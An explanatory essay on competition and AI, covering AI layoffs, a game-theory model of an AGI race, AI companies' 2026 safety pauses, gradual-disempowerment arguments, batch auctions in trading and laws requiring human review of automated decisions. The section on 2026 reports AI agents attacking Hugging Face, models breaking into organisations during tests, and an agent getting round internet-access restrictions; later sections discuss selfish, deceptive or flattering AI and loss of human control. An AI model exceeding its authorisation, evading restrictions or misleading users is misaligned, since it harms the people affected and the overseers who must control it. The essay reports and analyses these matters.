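The trap occurs only if layoffs outpace the economy's ability to reabsorb workers, according to Boston University's *New BU Research Reveals an “AI Layoff Trap”*. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas point to the payments company Block, which cut nearly half of its 10,000 staff in February 2026. Its chief executive, Jack Dorsey, said that AI had made many of the jobs unnecessary. Such statements are weak evidence, because a manager who has hired too many people may prefer to blame AI. According to MIT FutureTech's *Here’s a glimmer of hope about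 AI and jobs* (2025), American employers announced more than 150,000 layoffs in October 2025 and attributed about 50,000 of them to AI, but it was too soon to tell how far AI was responsible.

Overall employment figures show no collapse. An April report from the Yale Budget Lab, a research centre, found that the American labour market "largely reflects stability" (quoted in Fortune, 2026). Young workers are the main exception. Erik Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen of Stanford found that employment of people aged 22 to 25 in the occupations most exposed to AI had fallen by 16 per cent relative to other workers since late 2022. In August 2026 they put the gap at 19 per cent. Employment of older workers in the same occupations mostly held steady or grew, according to SIEPR, Stanford's institute for economic policy research. SIEPR also reports that other researchers have found similar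 effects on young people's hiring in Britain and the United States.

These findings concern who gets hired, and they don't show that layoffs are reducing firms' sales. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas say the clearest sign of the trap would be falling profits during mass layoffs, and they acknowledge that displacement has not yet been large or fast enough to cause this. They say they have identified a vulnerability, not diagnosed a crisis.

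Past stability may also be a poor guide to the future if AI improves enough. The economist Anton Korinek, quoted in Fortune, argues that if companies build artificial general intelligence, "we are not looking at another Industrial Revolution". In November 2026, Equitable Growth's *Five policy planks to prepare U.S. workers for dislocation* still called the pace and size of job losses from AI uncertain.

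### Racing for a prize worth less than nothing

Companies that develop AI affect one another more directly than firms that use it. Ethan Bueno de Mesquita, Wioletta Dziuda and Mattias Polborn modeled companies racing to develop artificial general intelligence (AGI), systems that match or exceed people at a wide range of mental tasks. The University of Chicago's *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety* explains that companies in the model expect enormous value from being first but have limited resources, so whatever they spend on speed they can't spend on safety.

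When more companies enter the race, each spends a larger share of its resources on speed, so AGI arrives sooner and the chance of a disaster rises. Companies may keep racing even when they expect AGI to do more harm than good, because a disaster would hurt them whether or not they take part.

An example with two companies shows how this can happen. The winner of the race gets a prize worth 100, unless the new system causes a catastrophe, which costs each company 500. If only one company races, it can be more careful, and the chance of catastrophe is 20 per cent. If both race, the chance is 25 per cent, and each is equally likely to win. The table shows each company's expected payoff, with the first company's number first.

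| | Second company races | Second company stays out |
|---|---|---|
| **First company races** | −87.5, −87.5 | −20, −100 |
| **First company stays out** | −100, −20 | 0, 0 |

Suppose the first company is sure that the second will race. If it stays out, it faces a 20 per cent chance of losing 500, an expected loss of 100. If it joins, the extra risk raises its expected loss by 25, to 125, but its chance of the prize is worth 37.5, so joining is better. Each company then expects to lose 87.5, although neither would have lost anything if both had stayed out.

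Both companies staying out is also a Nash equilibrium. A company that is sure its rival will stay out will do the same, because it would expect to lose 20 by racing alone. A believable promise to stay out could therefore stop the race, though a similar promise could not stop the ten firms from automating. But if the prize were worth 130, racing alone would bring an expected gain of 4, and each company would race even if it trusted the other to stay out.

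Bueno de Mesquita and his colleagues also found that if one company convincingly commits to safer, slower development, its competitors should slow down too, and all of them may be better off. Limiting the companies' resources is a less reliable way to improve safety. When there are few competitors, more resources can improve safety because the companies can then devote some to safety as well as speed.

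The results depend on how much more the winner gets than the runner-up. If a company that finished six months behind the winner could still sell its system to half the world, it would have less reason to hurry. Speed and safety may also conflict less than the model assumes. Customers want software that follows instructions, so some safety work also makes a product easier to sell.

### What AI companies did in 2026

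In February 2026 Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, rewrote its policy on what safeguards its models need. It had previously pledged to pause development if its safeguards were inadequate. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) reported that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. This fits the race model closely, since Anthropic made its restraint depend on what its rivals were doing. Such a pledge may also fail to slow rivals, because a company that can withdraw it whenever it puts the company at a disadvantage has not made the kind of commitment the model requires.

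David Kim's *Everyone wants to slow AI down. Nobody wants to lead the way* describes the departure of Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had worked at both Anthropic and OpenAI. On 8 September, Coxon wrote that the two companies were "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives". Four days later, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published *We Must Pace the Frontier*, in which he called for outside evaluators inside AI companies, industry-wide coordination on the pace of progress, and global cooperation.

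Amodei committed Anthropic to admitting the evaluators without waiting for anyone else. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised to match that commitment, according to the news agency ANI. One company's promise led to another's, as the race model predicts. But a company can admit evaluators without slowing its development of AI. Amodei asked for coordination on the pace of progress and did not offer to slow down alone. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta implied that the industry had no need to slow down together, though he said Meta had delayed a model over safety and security concerns.

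Bueno de Mesquita says that companies may support regulation because common rules relieve them of the pressure to sacrifice safety. That would explain why an executive might warn about AI while spending billions on it. But a company might also call for rules because it expects them to burden smaller rivals more, or because calling for them takes little effort and improves its reputation. All of these motives would produce the same public statements.

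Companies also stopped some of their work without waiting for an agreement, which is harder to explain as mere talk. In July, OpenAI found that a large group of its AI agents, programs that carry out tasks on their own, had probably attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI paused part of the training of its latest models for two weeks. It also delayed its largest planned run of reinforcement learning, a form of training by reward, until 28 August, according to its own account in *Path to Astra* (2026).

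Anthropic disclosed in July that its models had broken into three real organisations during badly configured tests. *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) reports that the company had stopped outside tests of its models' hacking ability and paused its riskier training for several weeks.

OpenAI stopped more of its work in September, after an agent in training got round restrictions on its internet access. The company said it would pause all other training, testing and use involving tools for its most capable models, according to the Press Trust of India. It also dropped its plan to release its GPT-6.1 Astra model in October. Reuters reported that the model had not reliably kept to what it was authorised to do (*OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*, 2026).

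These pauses show that an AI company can stop alone, but they are consistent with the race model, which concerns a catastrophe that harms everyone. A company whose agents break into another business faces lawsuits, investigations and the loss of customers, so it has its own reasons to stop and repair the fault. An AI model that exceeds its instructions is also a poor product. And a pause of a few weeks gives up little of a lead, whereas the race model concerns how a company divides its resources over the whole race.

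The pauses don't yet show whether rivals would slow down in response. Google announced a new leading model, Gemini 4 Argon, on 30 September, within days of OpenAI's latest pause, but it must have planned the announcement well before. A stronger test would be a company with no incident of its own holding back for many months while its competitors overtook it, but none had done so by early October 2026.

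## Could competition leave people with little influence over their institutions?

Ten firms that automate too much, or two companies that race to build AI, still have people in charge. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, argue that competition could eventually leave people in charge of very little, even if no person or AI system tries to seize power. *Gradual disempowerment* is the hypothesis that people lose influence over institutions step by step as AI replaces their work and judgement. The argument runs roughly as follows:

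1. Economies, states and cultures now serve people fairly well, but nothing guarantees that they always will.
2. They do so partly because people steer them deliberately, by voting and by choosing what to buy, and partly because they need people's work.
3. Competition rewards institutions for replacing people with AI that works better or more cheaply, and institutions that refuse eventually lose out to those that don't.
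4. Institutions that need people less have less reason to serve them, and votes and purchases also lose some of their force.
5. When people lose influence over one system, they find it harder to keep their influence over the others.

If all this is true, people could permanently lose the ability to direct their own future.

A café illustrates the second premise. The owner sells coffee to strangers because they can pay, and most of them can pay because somebody needs their work. According to Kulveit and colleagues, consumers account for about 70 per cent of spending in the American economy, and about 60 per cent of national income goes to workers. If AI did the work, most people would lose their wages and much of their power to decide what businesses make.

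Culture has a similar safeguard, because a custom that ruined everyone who followed it would disappear along with them. But if AI systems wrote most of what people read and also passed ideas to one another, a harmful idea could spread without healthy human followers.

Kulveit and colleagues distinguish two outcomes. In relative disempowerment, people may be richer than ever but have little say in what the economy produces or how the state governs. In absolute disempowerment, they can't meet their basic needs, perhaps because AI-run businesses outbid them for land and energy.

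### A government that doesn't need its citizens' taxes

Most governments get much of their money by taxing what people earn and spend. Suppose a government spends 10 on schools, and the pupils later earn enough more to pay an extra 15 in tax. Even a minister who doesn't care about children has a reason to fund the schools. If AI does most of the work, the same spending might bring in only 2. The schools then cost the government 8 more than they bring in, and they stay open only if ministers value them for other reasons or voters insist.

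People would also lose other ways of putting pressure on the government. A general strike achieves little if machines keep working. Soldiers can refuse to fire on a crowd, but a government with automated weapons and surveillance depends on fewer soldiers. Elections might continue, but if officials relied on AI to draft laws and predict their effects, voters and even politicians might not understand the choices well enough to change them. Each of these changes would make it easier for the government to ignore the public, even if no minister wanted to end democracy.

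The government could tax AI companies and pay everyone an income, but Kulveit and colleagues argue that people would then depend on the government while it was ceasing to depend on them. The companies could also spend some of their profits on lobbying against the tax, as tobacco companies lobbied for decades against rules that would have hurt their sales.

### What happened in countries that live on oil

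Some governments, which political scientists call *rentier states*, already get most of their money from oil or minerals and tax their citizens lightly. Kulveit and colleagues cite them as evidence that governments respond less to people whose taxes they don't need. *Position: Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks* (2026) goes further and claims that most citizens of Venezuela, Saudi Arabia and Oman live in abject poverty because their governments have no incentive to look after them.

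Saudi Arabia and Oman both used oil money to build schools and hospitals. In 2010 the United Nations Development Programme compared 135 countries' progress in income, health and schooling since 1970, and Oman came first. But citizens of both countries can't vote their monarchs out. Their situation is close to relative disempowerment, in which people live well but have little say.

Gulf rulers still need to prevent public unrest. In early 2011, as protests brought down the governments of Tunisia and Egypt, the Saudi king announced about $130 billion of spending on housing, jobs and benefits. A ruler with an automated police force might not have thought this spending necessary.

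Researchers disagree about how much oil harms democracy. Michael Ross studied 113 countries between 1971 and 1997 and reported in 2001 that those more dependent on oil exports tended to be less democratic. Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo followed individual countries over much longer periods and reported in 2011 that growing reliance on oil and minerals did not generally make them more authoritarian. Jørgen Juel Andersen and Ross replied in 2014 that oil did hinder democracy after the 1970s, when governments in developing countries began to collect profits that foreign companies had previously kept.

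Botswana and Norway are clear exceptions. Diamonds have long provided a large part of Botswana's public revenue, yet the country has held regular elections since independence in 1966, and in 2024 voters removed the party that had governed throughout that time. Norway was a stable democracy before it found oil, and it still taxes its citizens heavily. Resource money seems to help rulers who already face little opposition more than it weakens voters who can already remove a government.

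There is better evidence that taxation makes citizens more demanding. In 2020, Jonathan Weigel reported on a campaign to collect property tax in randomly chosen neighbourhoods of Kananga, a city in the Democratic Republic of Congo. He reported that residents of the taxed neighbourhoods were about five percentage points more likely to attend a public meeting or send the government an evaluation of its work. If that holds elsewhere, people who stopped paying tax might demand less of their government as well as mattering less to it.

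The comparison with oil states covers only part of the argument. Their governments can manage without much of their citizens' tax and labour, and in Qatar and the United Arab Emirates foreigners do nearly all the private-sector work. But these governments still rely on human officials, soldiers and police, and there is no example yet of a government that can replace them too.

### Earlier versions of the argument

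In 2021 the AI researcher Andrew Critch told several versions of one story in *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)*. In the first, companies buy software that manages their staff, and those that don't buy it fall behind. The most automated companies trade increasingly with one another in materials, construction and utilities, until they need nothing from anyone else. They sell people plenty of cheap goods, so regulators struggle to show in court that the companies do harm. But the companies' production gradually uses up things people need to live, such as farmland and drinking water.

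In another version, software replaces engineers before managers. In the first version, companies switched to digital currencies to avoid waiting for banks. In a third, the banks automate to keep up with the companies. Each version ends the same way. Critch compares the process to a group walking to a restaurant. If one person wanders off, the others keep going and he hurries to catch up, and it doesn't matter who walks in front. It may be easier to persuade the whole group to eat elsewhere than to persuade one member, and Critch thinks that restraining a single AI company might likewise achieve little.

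Critch tells the story three ways but gives it the same ending each time, so the repetition doesn't make that ending more likely. Some readers objected that a fully automated company could serve its shareholders faithfully and still trade as efficiently as any other. Shareholders need drinking water too, so Critch has to explain why their companies would stop acting for them. Critch later estimated a 50 per cent chance that people will gradually cede control to AI in a way that leads to extinction. Kulveit and colleagues quote this estimate, but it is a personal judgement.

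Hendrycks (2023), in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, argues that selection will probably make the most influential AI systems selfish, in the sense that they pursue their own goals with little regard for people. He imagines businesses giving their AI agents different limits. One agent must never break the law, while another only has to avoid getting caught breaking it. The second has more options, so it tends to earn more, and other businesses copy it.

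Whether the second agent earns more depends on enforcement. Suppose breaking a rule brings in 10 and the fine is 100. If regulators catch 5 per cent of violations, the agent gains 5 on average each time it breaks the rule. If they catch 15 per cent, it loses 5, and selection favours the agent that obeys.

### Who does the selecting?

AI systems meet the three conditions for selection. They vary because developers train different models and customers give them different instructions. Developers retain traits by copying successful models and reusing the methods that produced them. And some systems gain users and investment while others disappear. We can conclude from this that some traits will spread, but not which ones.

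In *The Selfish Machine?*, the philosophers Boudry and Friederich argue that Hendrycks chose the wrong model from biology. People decide which AI systems to copy, much as farmers decide which animals to breed, and they may choose obedient ones. The more people guide the process, the less it resembles evolution in the wild, and even fierce market competition need not favour selfish systems. OpenAI made this kind of choice when it shelved a model that had not reliably stayed within its authorisation.

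Breeders can also get traits they didn't want, as the egg farmers did when they chose the best layers and got aggressive hens. A company that keeps whichever sales agent brings in the most revenue may similarly end up with one that misleads customers, and never find out. Domestication protects people only if they can detect the faults they want to remove. Boudry still takes the danger seriously. In Quillette's *Why AI Is Not About to Go Feral* (2026), he describes natural selection as a proven way to produce selfish and aggressive creatures, and says it works in software too.

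Hendrycks adds that people will have less influence over selection if AI systems develop their own successors. He expects evolution to be fast, because millions or billions of AI generations could fit into a human lifetime. But selection for success in business can't happen faster than business results come in. If a system makes a thousand altered copies of itself in an hour, there is no way to tell which copies will keep their customers until the customers decide whether to come back.

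### Do those who refuse disappear?

Kulveit and colleagues say that AI will eventually displace those who resist it. But as the replicator example showed, even a large advantage can take decades to spread through an industry by selection alone. Selection among countries is slower still. Tanisha Fazal counted 207 states that had existed at some time since 1816. Of these, 66 had died, but hardly any died violently after 1945. A country that kept human judges and officials might grow more slowly than its neighbours and still last indefinitely. That could change if AI gave some countries a military advantage large enough to make conquest easy again.

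AI can spread much faster when institutions that could have refused it adopt it anyway. Kulveit and colleagues call one way this could happen *anticipatory disinvestment*. Suppose students expect software to outdo human translators within five years, so few train. Five years later, agencies can't find enough translators and buy the software, even if a well-trained person would have done better. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) describes another way, in which AI sets the pace of an activity and only more AI can keep up, as has already happened in the fastest share trading.

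People choose to adopt AI in these cases, so they may be able to change their minds. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, point out that handing over decisions does not by itself permanently disempower people. They may keep the right to decide, an alternative to the system, and institutions that can revise the arrangement. The loss becomes permanent only when there is no realistic way to reverse it, and showing that requires separate evidence. For example, an agency that wants human translators again can train some, as long as a few people still know how to teach them.

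### Would owners and voters let it happen?

In *Gradual Empowerment?* (Marginal Revolution, 2025), the economist Tyler Cowen saw no good argument that AI systems would collude against people. He thought American and Chinese systems were unlikely to cooperate much, so checks and balances would survive. But Kulveit and colleagues don't assume collusion, and the pattern on Schelling's board formed without it. Cowen also asked when humans were ever in control. That question is harder to answer, because Kulveit and colleagues have no measure of how much influence people have now.

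In *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, Tom Davidson accepts that most people could lose influence but doubts that everyone would. If AI does all the work, the income goes to the AI's owners, who are people. The few dozen people who run the leading governments and AI companies could also ask truthful AI advisers where events were heading. They are few enough to negotiate, and they deal with one another repeatedly, which makes cooperation easier. Davidson guesses that everyone losing power despite *aligned* AI (AI that does what the people it serves want) is ten times less likely than an extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by misaligned AI.

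His point about ownership depends on whether AI systems can own anything. Suppose people own 99 per cent of all capital, AI-run companies with no human owners hold the rest, and all capital earns 10 per cent a year. If people spend four percentage points of that return and reinvest six, while the AI-run companies reinvest everything, those companies will hold half of all capital after about 124 years. If the law requires every company to have human owners, companies like these can't exist and their share is zero. Competition doesn't obviously create pressure against such a law, since, as Davidson notes, a person can let an AI system invest freely and still own the proceeds.

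Kulveit replied that owners might not control what they own. Britain's tax authority collects money in the king's name, but the king has little say in how the government spends it. The history behind this example doesn't fit the argument well, though, because English kings lost power through open conflict rather than too gradually to notice. Charles I fought a civil war against Parliament and was executed, and James II was deposed.

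In *Gradual Disempowerment Shell Games and Flinches*, Kulveit also questions whose interests the advisers would serve. Large companies and governments build the most capable systems, so those systems are more likely to serve the institutions that run them than individual citizens. He complains that critics answer a concern about one part of society by pointing to another part that will fix it. If he says people will lose their incomes, they reply that the state will redistribute money. If he says the state will need people less, they reply that culture and democracy will restrain it. The complaint is fair when the part that is supposed to help has the same weakness. But the links between these parts can also protect people, for example when they vote to defend their incomes or spend money to defend their votes.

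*How to Count AIs* (2026), a law paper, responds to this worry by saying that people will still be able to vote, elect representatives and regulate AI. That assumes votes will still influence governments, which Kulveit and colleagues doubt. The example of retired people is somewhat reassuring, because they do little paid work but vote in large numbers, and governments hesitate to cut their pensions. However, they also have the support of younger workers who expect to retire one day.

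Davidson himself suggests how people might fail to act even when good advice is available. In his scenario, about 20 leading developers compete for customers, many of whom prefer an assistant that flatters them and plays down distant risks, so developers sell them one. Truthful assistants are still on sale, but the people who use them are a shrinking minority, and everyone else takes their warnings as an attack. This scenario requires AI that is somewhat unfaithful to its users' interests, but not AI that seeks power. Davidson doubts that this partial misalignment would last, since people could use AI to improve alignment over the years.

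Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that gradual scenarios include only feedback that makes matters worse and leave out organised opposition. Kulveit and colleagues do discuss strikes, protests and regulation, but mainly as things that AI would weaken. Jedlička expects that people could start serious conflicts over AI merely because they believe it is about to transform society. This possibility makes a smooth decline less likely, but the opponents might not win, and their victory might not be good for most people.

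### Attempts to model and measure it

Researchers have started to quantify this process, but their results depend heavily on their assumptions. *Artificial General Intelligence and the End of Human Employment* (2025) defines human economic power as people's share of all labour income, and assumes that wages fall exponentially as AI does more of the work. Human power then falls to zero when AI does all the work. By this definition, someone who lives comfortably on rents and dividends has no economic power, so the model can't address Davidson's argument about owners.

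*Policy Myopia as a Mechanism of Gradual Disempowerment in Post-AGI Governance* (Sahoo, 2026) simulates governments that concentrate on visible crises and neglect slower problems. Their long-term planners leave or move to emergency work, so officials hand more decisions to AI and become less able to question it. In the simulation, people's capacity to govern falls past the point of recovery in 15 to 20 years, or 25 to 35 if governments adopt standard safeguards, such as ways to challenge AI decisions. These timespans are results of the model, not forecasts based on how quickly real governments have lost expertise.

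*The enrichment paradox* (2026) models how dependence on AI could become irreversible. In a society that starts out independent, people keep nearly all their skills until AI passes a certain level of capability, and then those skills collapse. A society that is already dependent never recovers its skills, even if the AI is weak. The model is partly fitted to the fall in average mathematics scores in the OECD's international school tests between 2003 and 2022. But pupils took the last tests before the release of ChatGPT, so the fall isn't evidence of how chatbots affect people's skills.

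To measure people's influence directly, Kulveit and colleagues suggest tracking AI's share of national income, the share of major company decisions that AI makes, and the complexity of new laws. Each could rise without people losing influence. Laws can grow more complicated for reasons unrelated to AI, and a company may hand a decision to software that it could easily switch off. Researchers could also measure how often staff overrule an automated system, how long an institution could work without the system, and how long people harmed by the system need to get it changed, which took Robodebt's victims about four years.

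## What can change where a competitive process ends up?

People who dislike where competition is heading can try to change what it rewards, which practices it allows, who pays for the harm, or whether competitors can commit to acting together. Journals that accept studies before anyone knows the results have changed what scientists gain by being careless. The hockey league banned playing without a helmet. A charge per animal on the pasture makes herders pay for the harm they do, and the proposed tax on automated tasks would do the same for firms. The southern railways committed together to a date for moving their tracks.

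These remedies have different drawbacks. If lawmakers ban a practice that is still profitable, every competitor has a reason to look for a way around the ban. An agreement among competitors can end a race that hurts them, but it can also end price competition that helps their customers. Governments objected to landlords sharing data through RealPage for this second reason.

### Making speed stop paying

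A change in exchange rules might change what the trading race rewards. Budish and colleagues proposed that exchanges replace continuous trading with *frequent batch auctions*. An exchange would collect orders for a short interval, such as a tenth of a second, then clear them together at the one price that matches the number of shares wanted with the number for sale. Within an interval, an early order would have no advantage over a late one.

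Take the market maker who is offering a share at £100.01 when news makes it worth £100.05. If the news comes halfway through the interval, the firm has 50 thousandths of a second left, which is plenty of time to cancel. Even if it fails to cancel, its rivals now have to outbid one another. A firm that bids £100.01 loses to one that bids £100.02, so the price rises to nearly £100.05, which the market maker receives.

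Speed would still help when news arrives just before an interval ends, but a firm that is 10 millionths of a second faster than its rivals could use that lead in only one interval in 10,000. Longer intervals make a speed advantage smaller. *Libra* (2019) considers a trader who is a thousandth of a second slower than a rival, and assumes that each is equally likely to win if both get into the same batch. The slower trader wins 25 per cent of the time if batches last two thousandths of a second, and about 33 per cent if they last three. With batches of a tenth of a second, the same formula gives 49.5 per cent.

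*Comparing Market Mechanism Efficiencies* (2026) raises the objection that everyone has to wait for the batch to clear, including traders for whom delay is costly. A tenth of a second doesn't matter to someone saving for retirement, but a firm that has just bought in one market and needs to sell in another could lose money in that time. *Clearing time randomization and transaction fees for auction market design* (2024) concludes that neither design is best by every measure or for every group. *Optimal Rebate Design* (2025) cites more favourable work by Jusselin and colleagues, who calculated the best auction length using data from the European exchange Euronext and found that auctions often outperform continuous trading, though they did not test this in a trial.

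*Minimalist Market Design* (2024) reports that no major exchange had adopted the proposal, although some had tested related ideas. Exchanges have little reason to adopt it. Budish explained in a talk hosted by the investment firm a16z crypto that modern exchanges make their money from selling data and speed, not from trading fees. An exchange that ended the race would lose some of that income.

The nearest thing to a test comes from Europe, where a few venues, notably one run by Cboe, hold periodic auctions alongside the continuous market. According to *Comparing Market Mechanism Efficiencies*, the EU's securities regulator began looking into these auctions in 2018 because it suspected that traders were using them to get around a cap on "dark" trading, in which nobody sees the orders beforehand. In April 2026 the regulator reported that open continuous trading had declined between 2022 and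 2025, while these auctions and some other kinds of trading had grown. This growth shows demand for the auctions, but some of it may come from traders who want to hide their orders. Firms also still need to be fast in the main market as long as it stays continuous.

Taiwan's stock exchange moved the other way in March 2020, switching to continuous trading after years of clearing orders in batches every few seconds. Its experience shows that a market can work in batches, but we can still only predict how much investors would save if a large continuous market switched to them.

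### Laws that require a human decision

Laws on automated decisions mostly restrict what institutions may do, without changing how much they save by automating. Three of these laws require some human involvement.

| Law | What it requires | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| EU data protection regulation (GDPR), Article 22 | No decision with serious effects on a person based solely on automated processing, with three exceptions | In force since 2018; lawmakers are considering changes to the regulation |
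| EU AI Act, Articles 14 and 26 | People must be able to oversee high-risk systems, and users must assign competent people to do so | Applies from 2 December 2027, or 2 August 2028 for AI built into products |
| California's SB 947 | No firing or disciplining of employees based solely on an automated system | Applies from 1 July 2027 |

Article 22 makes exceptions for decisions that are necessary for a contract, that a law authorises or that the person has explicitly agreed to. Where a company relies on a contract or on consent, the person can still demand that a human intervene and contest the decision themselves.

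Courts have been stricter with companies than the word "solely" seems to require. A company could otherwise evade the rule by paying a clerk to approve whatever the software recommends. In December 2023 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that a German credit bureau was itself making an automated decision when it produced a score that lenders relied on heavily. Turki (2026), in *Workplace Data Abuses Could Soon Be Harder to Uncover*, describes a case brought by four Uber drivers whose accounts the company had closed after its software flagged them for fraud. The court found that Uber had not shown meaningful human intervention for three of the four. Nobody had heard the drivers' side, and Uber had not proved that its reviewers had enough information and authority to overrule the software.

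In November 2025 the European Commission proposed changing Article 22 as part of the Digital Omnibus, a package meant to simplify EU digital law. At present, a person's ability to make the decision equally well counts against a company's claim that automation was necessary. Turki explains that under the proposal, a human alternative would no longer be enough to defeat that claim. The campaign group EDRi (2026) objected that this would make Article 22 weaker than a prohibition with limited exceptions.

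The member states' governments seem to agree with EDRi on this. Their first draft appeared to drop the change, according to EDRi's *Assessment of the first draft* (2026), and the change is not among the amendments listed in a June note from the Council of the EU, *Omnibus VII (Digital)* (2026). The governments agreed their position on 21 October, but talks can't begin until the European Parliament adopts its own, as Legal 500's *Two-Minute Recap Data Protection Law Matters Around The Globe* (2026) noted in late November. Article 22 therefore still applies in its original form, and the change could return.

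The AI Act, the EU's general law on AI, sets more detailed requirements for the reviewer. The uses it classes as high-risk include hiring, credit scoring and deciding who gets public benefits. The person overseeing a high-risk system must be able to understand its limits, override it and stop it, and must stay alert to *automation bias*, the tendency to trust software too much. These duties were due to apply from August 2026, but a separate part of the omnibus postponed them to the dates in the table after the Commission argued that companies first needed technical standards to follow. That part was adopted on 29 June, according to the Society for Computers & Law's *EU Council backs simpler data protection, cookie and cyber reporting rules* (2026).

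California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed SB 947 on 30 September 2026. If an employer relies "primarily" on an automated system's output to discipline or fire someone, a person must corroborate the decision with evidence such as personnel files or witness interviews. An employer that can't corroborate the output may not use it. The employer must also tell the employee that it relied on the system. National Law Review's *California's 'No Robo Bosses Act'* (2026) notes that the law doesn't define "primarily relies", so the courts will probably have to define it.

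Newsom had vetoed a broader bill in 2025. *Calif. Gov. Vetoes Regulation Of AI In Employment Decisions* (Elletson, 2025) quotes his complaint that it burdened businesses "using even the most innocuous tools". Unlike the new law, that bill covered hiring and independent contractors, according to National Law Review's *The Robots Are Here! California Enacts AI Restrictions For the Workplace* (2026). So the new law would not help a driver like the four in the Uber case if California treats that driver as a contractor.

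The law's effect will depend on enforcement. The text, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 947* (2026), sets a civil penalty of $500 per violation. If a proper check costs an employer $100 of a manager's time, skipping it is cheaper on average unless officials catch at least one violation in five. But officials can also seek punitive damages in court. Once they show that an employer used a system to discipline someone, the employer must prove either that it did not primarily rely on the system or that it followed the rules.

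### Do human reviewers correct the software?

All three laws assume that a person will catch at least some of the software's mistakes. Most of the research on this concerns software that predicts whether a defendant will reoffend or miss a court date, and it doesn't show people simply approving whatever they see. *Man and machine* (2026), a review of this research, describes a laboratory study in which people changed their predictions in only 7 per cent of cases after seeing the software's advice. In another study, judges followed the recommendations of a widely used risk score 70 per cent of the time. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) cites Megan Stevenson's finding that judges in Kentucky adjusted to a new risk tool and then drifted back towards their old habits.

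Overruling software can add errors as well as remove them. Suppose a system makes 100 recommendations, of which 20 are wrong. One reviewer overrules 20 of the 100 at random. On average, she fixes 4 mistakes and reverses 16 correct recommendations, so the number of errors rises from 20 to 32. Another reviewer overrules only 5, all of them wrong, and the number of errors falls to 15. If an employer reported only how often the reviewers disagreed with the software, the first would look like the better safeguard.

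Many real reviewers resemble the first more than the second. Ben Green and Yiling Chen found in 2019 that people who saw the software's predictions did better than people who didn't, but worse than the software alone. Mitchell Hoffman, Lisa Kahn and Danielle Li reported in 2018 that managers who overruled a hiring test more often ended up with workers who left sooner. *Man and machine* reports that in criminal sentencing, a defendant's age, job and race helped to predict when judges would depart from the software's advice, and that these departures tended to lengthen Black defendants' sentences. The same review cites a study in which some judges outperformed the software, so the choice of reviewer matters.

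Reviewers can also fail in the cases where the law relies on them. *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?* (2026) cites an experiment by Sele and Chugunova in which people monitoring a system were less likely to step in when its recommendations were least accurate. Better software may not solve this. In 2022, Fabrizio Dell'Acqua reported an experiment in which he gave 181 recruiters AI recommendations of differing quality, and those with the better system paid less attention to the applications.

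These findings may not carry over to ordinary workplaces. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) notes that much of the evidence comes from controlled studies of artificial checking tasks. Office reviewers may also see only some of a system's decisions, and *Beyond accuracy* (2026), a study of AI in public services, points out that oversight depends partly on which outputs reach reviewers. If a system sends them only the cases it rates as doubtful, nobody sees the mistakes it makes in the other cases.

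Outside the laboratory, competition can also discourage careful review. A thorough one costs an employer money, while most of the benefit goes to the worker who keeps a job. If a ten-minute glance satisfies the law as well as a two-hour inquiry, a firm that pays for the inquiry has higher costs than its rivals. The likely result is the decoupling that Meyer and Rowan described, in which reviews satisfy the law but change few decisions. *READY or Not* (2026) warns that compulsory oversight can then give false assurance. Regulators could reduce this risk by slipping cases with known errors into the queue and counting how many the reviewers catch.

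### Do strict governments lose out?

If firms can leave, a government that regulates them may end up with fewer jobs and less tax. Law360's *Calif. Legislators OK Requiring Oversight Of Workplace AI* reports that California's Chamber of Commerce made this kind of argument when it campaigned against overregulating AI, which it said could hurt the state's competitiveness. The European Commission also presents the Digital Omnibus as a competitiveness measure, worth up to €5 billion in administrative savings by 2029. That is about 0.03 per cent of the EU's annual output, so the savings alone are unlikely to decide where companies settle.

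Governments sometimes undercut one another. In 1978 the US Supreme Court ruled that a national bank could charge customers in any state the interest rates allowed in its home state. South Dakota abolished its limit on interest rates in 1980, and Citibank moved its credit card business there. Delaware soon followed, and other states loosened their limits to keep their banks.

Strict rules can spread too. More than a dozen American states have adopted California's limits on car exhaust. ITPro's *California bans firing by ‘robo boss’* (2026) reports that a handful of other states are working on laws like SB 947. Brazil modelled much of its 2018 data protection law on the European one, including a right to have automated decisions reviewed, but by the end of 2019 the law no longer required a human reviewer.

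The main difference between these cases is whose location decides which rule applies. After 1978 a credit card company could avoid a state's limit on interest rates by moving its office to another state, and still keep its customers in the first. A carmaker can't avoid California's exhaust rules by moving its factory, because the rules apply to cars sold in California. European data protection law also covers foreign companies that serve people in the EU, and SB 947 protects employees in California wherever the software comes from. Some businesses can also move more easily than others. A call centre that serves Los Angeles can move to Texas much more easily than a warehouse can.

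Strict rules still have drawbacks for a large market, even if companies can't avoid them by moving. Rebecca Janssen and colleagues estimated in 2022 that the GDPR led about a third of the apps in Google's store to leave it, and that the rate at which new apps entered fell by half. Some of those apps may have depended on data that their users would not have wanted to give. Berjon, in *A Real Digital Omnibus for European Competitiveness and Security*, argues that dependable rules help an economy because people invest where they can trust the protections, but he does not measure this effect.

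Little of this is selection in the strict sense, since governments rarely disappear because of tough employment laws. The pressure works mainly through politicians' expectations. If they believe companies will leave, they may weaken a law before any company has left, so claims about competitiveness need evidence that firms have moved or would move.

### What does the designer have to know?

Hayek's argument about knowledge applies to remedies as well as central planning. Regulators who try to choose an outcome need facts that are scattered among the people they regulate, and those people will respond in ways the regulators didn't foresee. Alaska's cap on halibut protected the fish but also led boats to race each other for the catch. Europe's cap on dark trading may have pushed traders into auctions that someone else had proposed for a different purpose.

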